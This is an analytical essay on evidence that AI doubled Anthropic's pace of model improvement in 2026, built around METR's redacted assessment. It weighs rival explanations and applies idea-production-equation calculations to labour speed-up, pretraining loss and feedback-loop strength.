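The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

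Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

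The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress per year.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. The gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The 1.9 also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models.

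After weighing the redacted evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

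METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this finding.

### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

A change in training methods could have produced a similar acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning.

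*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief LessWrong posts, points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was about the same size. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, so the leading models are not improving four times as fast as before. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

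If so, the change would appear in the idea production equation as a rise in δ, the constant that sets the overall pace, with no implied increase in research labour. METR accepts that other causes mattered at the start. Its reasons for thinking that AI sustains the faster pace now are redacted, so outsiders cannot easily choose between the two explanations.

A jump from a large new model can also look like an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than if the jump were counted as part of the slope.

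### From doubled progress to research labour

Cotra calculates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let M be the overall speed-up and w the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software progress must then speed up by a factor of:

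1 + (M − 1)/w

With M at 2, the factor is 3 if software supplied half of earlier progress and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in software research and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. Research effort is then the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

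The table starts from the upper end of that range, with M at 2 and w at one-half, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Software speed-up to explain | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 times |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 5 | 25 times |
| Software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
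| AI caused 80 percent of the extra progress | 2.1 | 4.6 times |
| Experiment compute has a weight of two-thirds | 3 | 27 times |
| Experiment compute rose to twice its old trend | 3 | 4.5 times |
| σ is 0.9 | 3 | 10.5 times |
| σ is 0.5 | 3 | Impossible |

In the 80 percent case, other causes alone would have made software progress 1.4 times as fast, so only the remaining factor of 2.1 has to come from AI.

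The last row matters for the debate about bottlenecks. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour can at most double research effort. Extra labour alone could triple the pace of software progress only if σ were above about 0.61. If Anthropic's software is improving three times as fast, then either labour can replace experiments fairly well or something besides labour has increased too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may have given experiments a larger share of its chips.

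Labour in this calculation means how fast each researcher works, not how many researchers there are. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting Anthropic's staff in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring would achieve much less, because new staff duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6 and labour as half of the input, tripling the pace of software progress would take 39 times as many people.

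### Using up the easy ideas faster

Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, this difficulty also rises 2.5 times as fast, while the human staff grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. For this reason, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times as much labour, though she calls the estimate very uncertain.

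That adjustment may be too small. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that research input grew by about 1.08 log points a year if staff and computing power have equal weight. If progress was steady at the time, rising difficulty offset all of that growth. The next table applies the same rate to a laboratory whose software progress suddenly speeds up, and assumes that AI labour makes up the entire shortfall in research input.

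| Pace of software progress | Labour needed at first | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 14 times | 31 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 26 times | 77 times |

A tenfold gain in labour would be enough to double the pace of software progress for about five months. Tripling the pace for half a year would take a far larger gain than anyone at Anthropic has reported. If Anthropic's software progress is near the top of Cotra's range, either AI became a large help only very recently or something else caused much of the acceleration.

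### What staff and code counts suggest

Anthropic's employees have given a similar figure. In informal polls, those using the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

In the model, a twelvefold increase in labour would at first make software progress about 3.5 times as fast. If software supplied half of earlier progress, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. But this agreement is weak support, because plausible changes to Cotra's assumptions give from about 3 to 27 times as much labour. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a gain for one person does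 not speed up the whole company equally.

People may also be reporting how much faster they work, while the model's input is how much more valuable their work becomes. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only a factor of 1.4 to 2. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling the value of labour would make overall progress about 20 percent faster.

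Code output gives a measure that doesn't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the modelling. Even if Kwa is right, a lower limit of 2 is compatible with Cotra's 10 but does little to confirm it.

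Outside researchers had doubted smaller gains only months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treated a fourfold gain as equivalent to every technical employee doing in one hour what would take four without AI, and considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's systems were helping that much. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

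### Pretraining loss

Benchmark scores depend partly on which tasks developers train their models to do. Pretraining loss avoids this problem by measuring how well a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next piece of text rises from 37 to 47 percent.

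Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data on these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that research sped up sevenfold. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI improved its models mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. Because loss was barely falling, even a moderate improvement in pretraining afterwards would produce a large ratio.

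OpenAI doesn't attribute most of the faster decline to AI either. It gives more credit to long-term research and investment in computing power than to automation, though AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Squaring seven, as in Cotra's calculation, would give about 50 times as much labour, but that calculation is valid only if AI labour is the only input that has grown faster than before.

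The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that loss has fallen over time at Anthropic too, and discusses whether companies could use it to set shared limits on AI development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with AECI scores in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

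| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet while loss hardly changed. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so the two measures can diverge for years.

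Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. Near the floor, a small fall in loss could correspond to a large gain in ability. In the idea production equation, A should be the amount of research labour that software gets out of a chip. Neither loss nor AECI measures that directly, so a forecaster who uses either one as A has to guess how it translates into research labour.

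### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This estimate implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of how often its models complete internal research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person only about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same 80 percent success rate on three-hour tasks, and Naam extrapolates that GPT-6 Astra would reach it on tasks of about 11 hours. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of its research and development tasks but completed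 none autonomously.

Naam returned to the subject in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which adds data from Google and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research is growing. At OpenAI, the length of task that models could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

These records are good evidence that AI is far from doing research alone, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up the people who use it. A researcher who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes may still get several times as much done. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, which is consistent with both large gains in labour and Naam's short task lengths.

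Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to reconcile with METR's findings, if the faster pace lasts. Suppose each 1 percent of software progress improves AI labour enough to produce another b percent. That further progress produces b² percent, and so on. The rounds add up to 1/(1−b) percent, so steady software progress is 1/(1−b) times as fast as it would be without the feedback. With b at 0.1 to 0.2, software progress would be only 11 to 25 percent faster. For feedback alone to keep it twice as fast, b would have to be 0.5, and to keep it three times as fast, 0.67.

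METR's findings do not refute Naam, because a one-off increase in labour can also double the pace of progress for a while before it fades. Naam's November essay does not resolve the difference, because it uses little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail than OpenAI. Even a feedback loop strong enough to triple the pace of software progress would not sustain itself.

The loop's present strength also doesn't determine its later strength. In the equation, the strength b is r multiplied by AI's share of research effort. If b is 0.15, AI could be supplying a tenth of the effort with an r of 1.5, and the loop would sustain itself once AI supplied two-thirds of the effort. But AI could also be supplying half of the effort with an r of 0.3, in which case the loop would be too weak to sustain itself even with full automation.

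### Why acceleration during automation does not reveal r

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. With a fixed stock of chips, the acceleration can keep compounding after full automation only if r exceeds 1. We cannot infer that r exceeds 1 from the acceleration seen so far, because AI is still taking over new tasks. Each new task adds to research effort, but this source of growth ends once AI has taken over every task.

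Let n be the growth rate of the human workforce and u the rate at which AI multiplies its output. If labour is the only input, the growth rate of software, g, changes at a proportional rate of:

(dg/dt)/g = λ(n + u) − βg

Progress accelerates whenever the first term is larger than the second. This can happen at any value of β, and therefore of r, if u is high enough.

Suppose two laboratories have returns of 0.7 and 1.4. Both have a λ of 1, staff that grow by 0.86 log points a year, and a history of steady progress. AI then doubles each laboratory's effective labour every six months for a year and a half, by which time it does all the research. After that, the stock of chips stays fixed and research effort grows only as fast as the software improves. The table shows each laboratory's pace of software progress relative to its earlier steady pace.

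| Month | AI's multiplication of labour | Pace with r = 0.7 | Pace with r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 | Grows with software | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 30 | Grows with software | 1.5 | 17 |

For the first 18 months, the two laboratories accelerate by the same factor. Each advance raises the difficulty of further progress less at the laboratory with higher returns, but that laboratory was already advancing faster, so the two effects cancel. Once automation is complete, the laboratory with higher returns keeps accelerating while the other slows down.

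Anthropic's doubled pace is consistent with r either above or below 1. METR thinks there is a substantial risk that progress will accelerate further, and it could be right about the next year even if r is below 1. A laboratory with r above 1 might also show little acceleration at first, because people still supply most of the research effort.

A better test would follow software progress month by month as researchers start using a new internal model. The size of the initial jump would help estimate λ, and how quickly progress slowed before the next model arrived would help estimate β. Outsiders would need measurements of algorithmic progress to run this test, but Anthropic removed METR's estimates of it from the published assessment.
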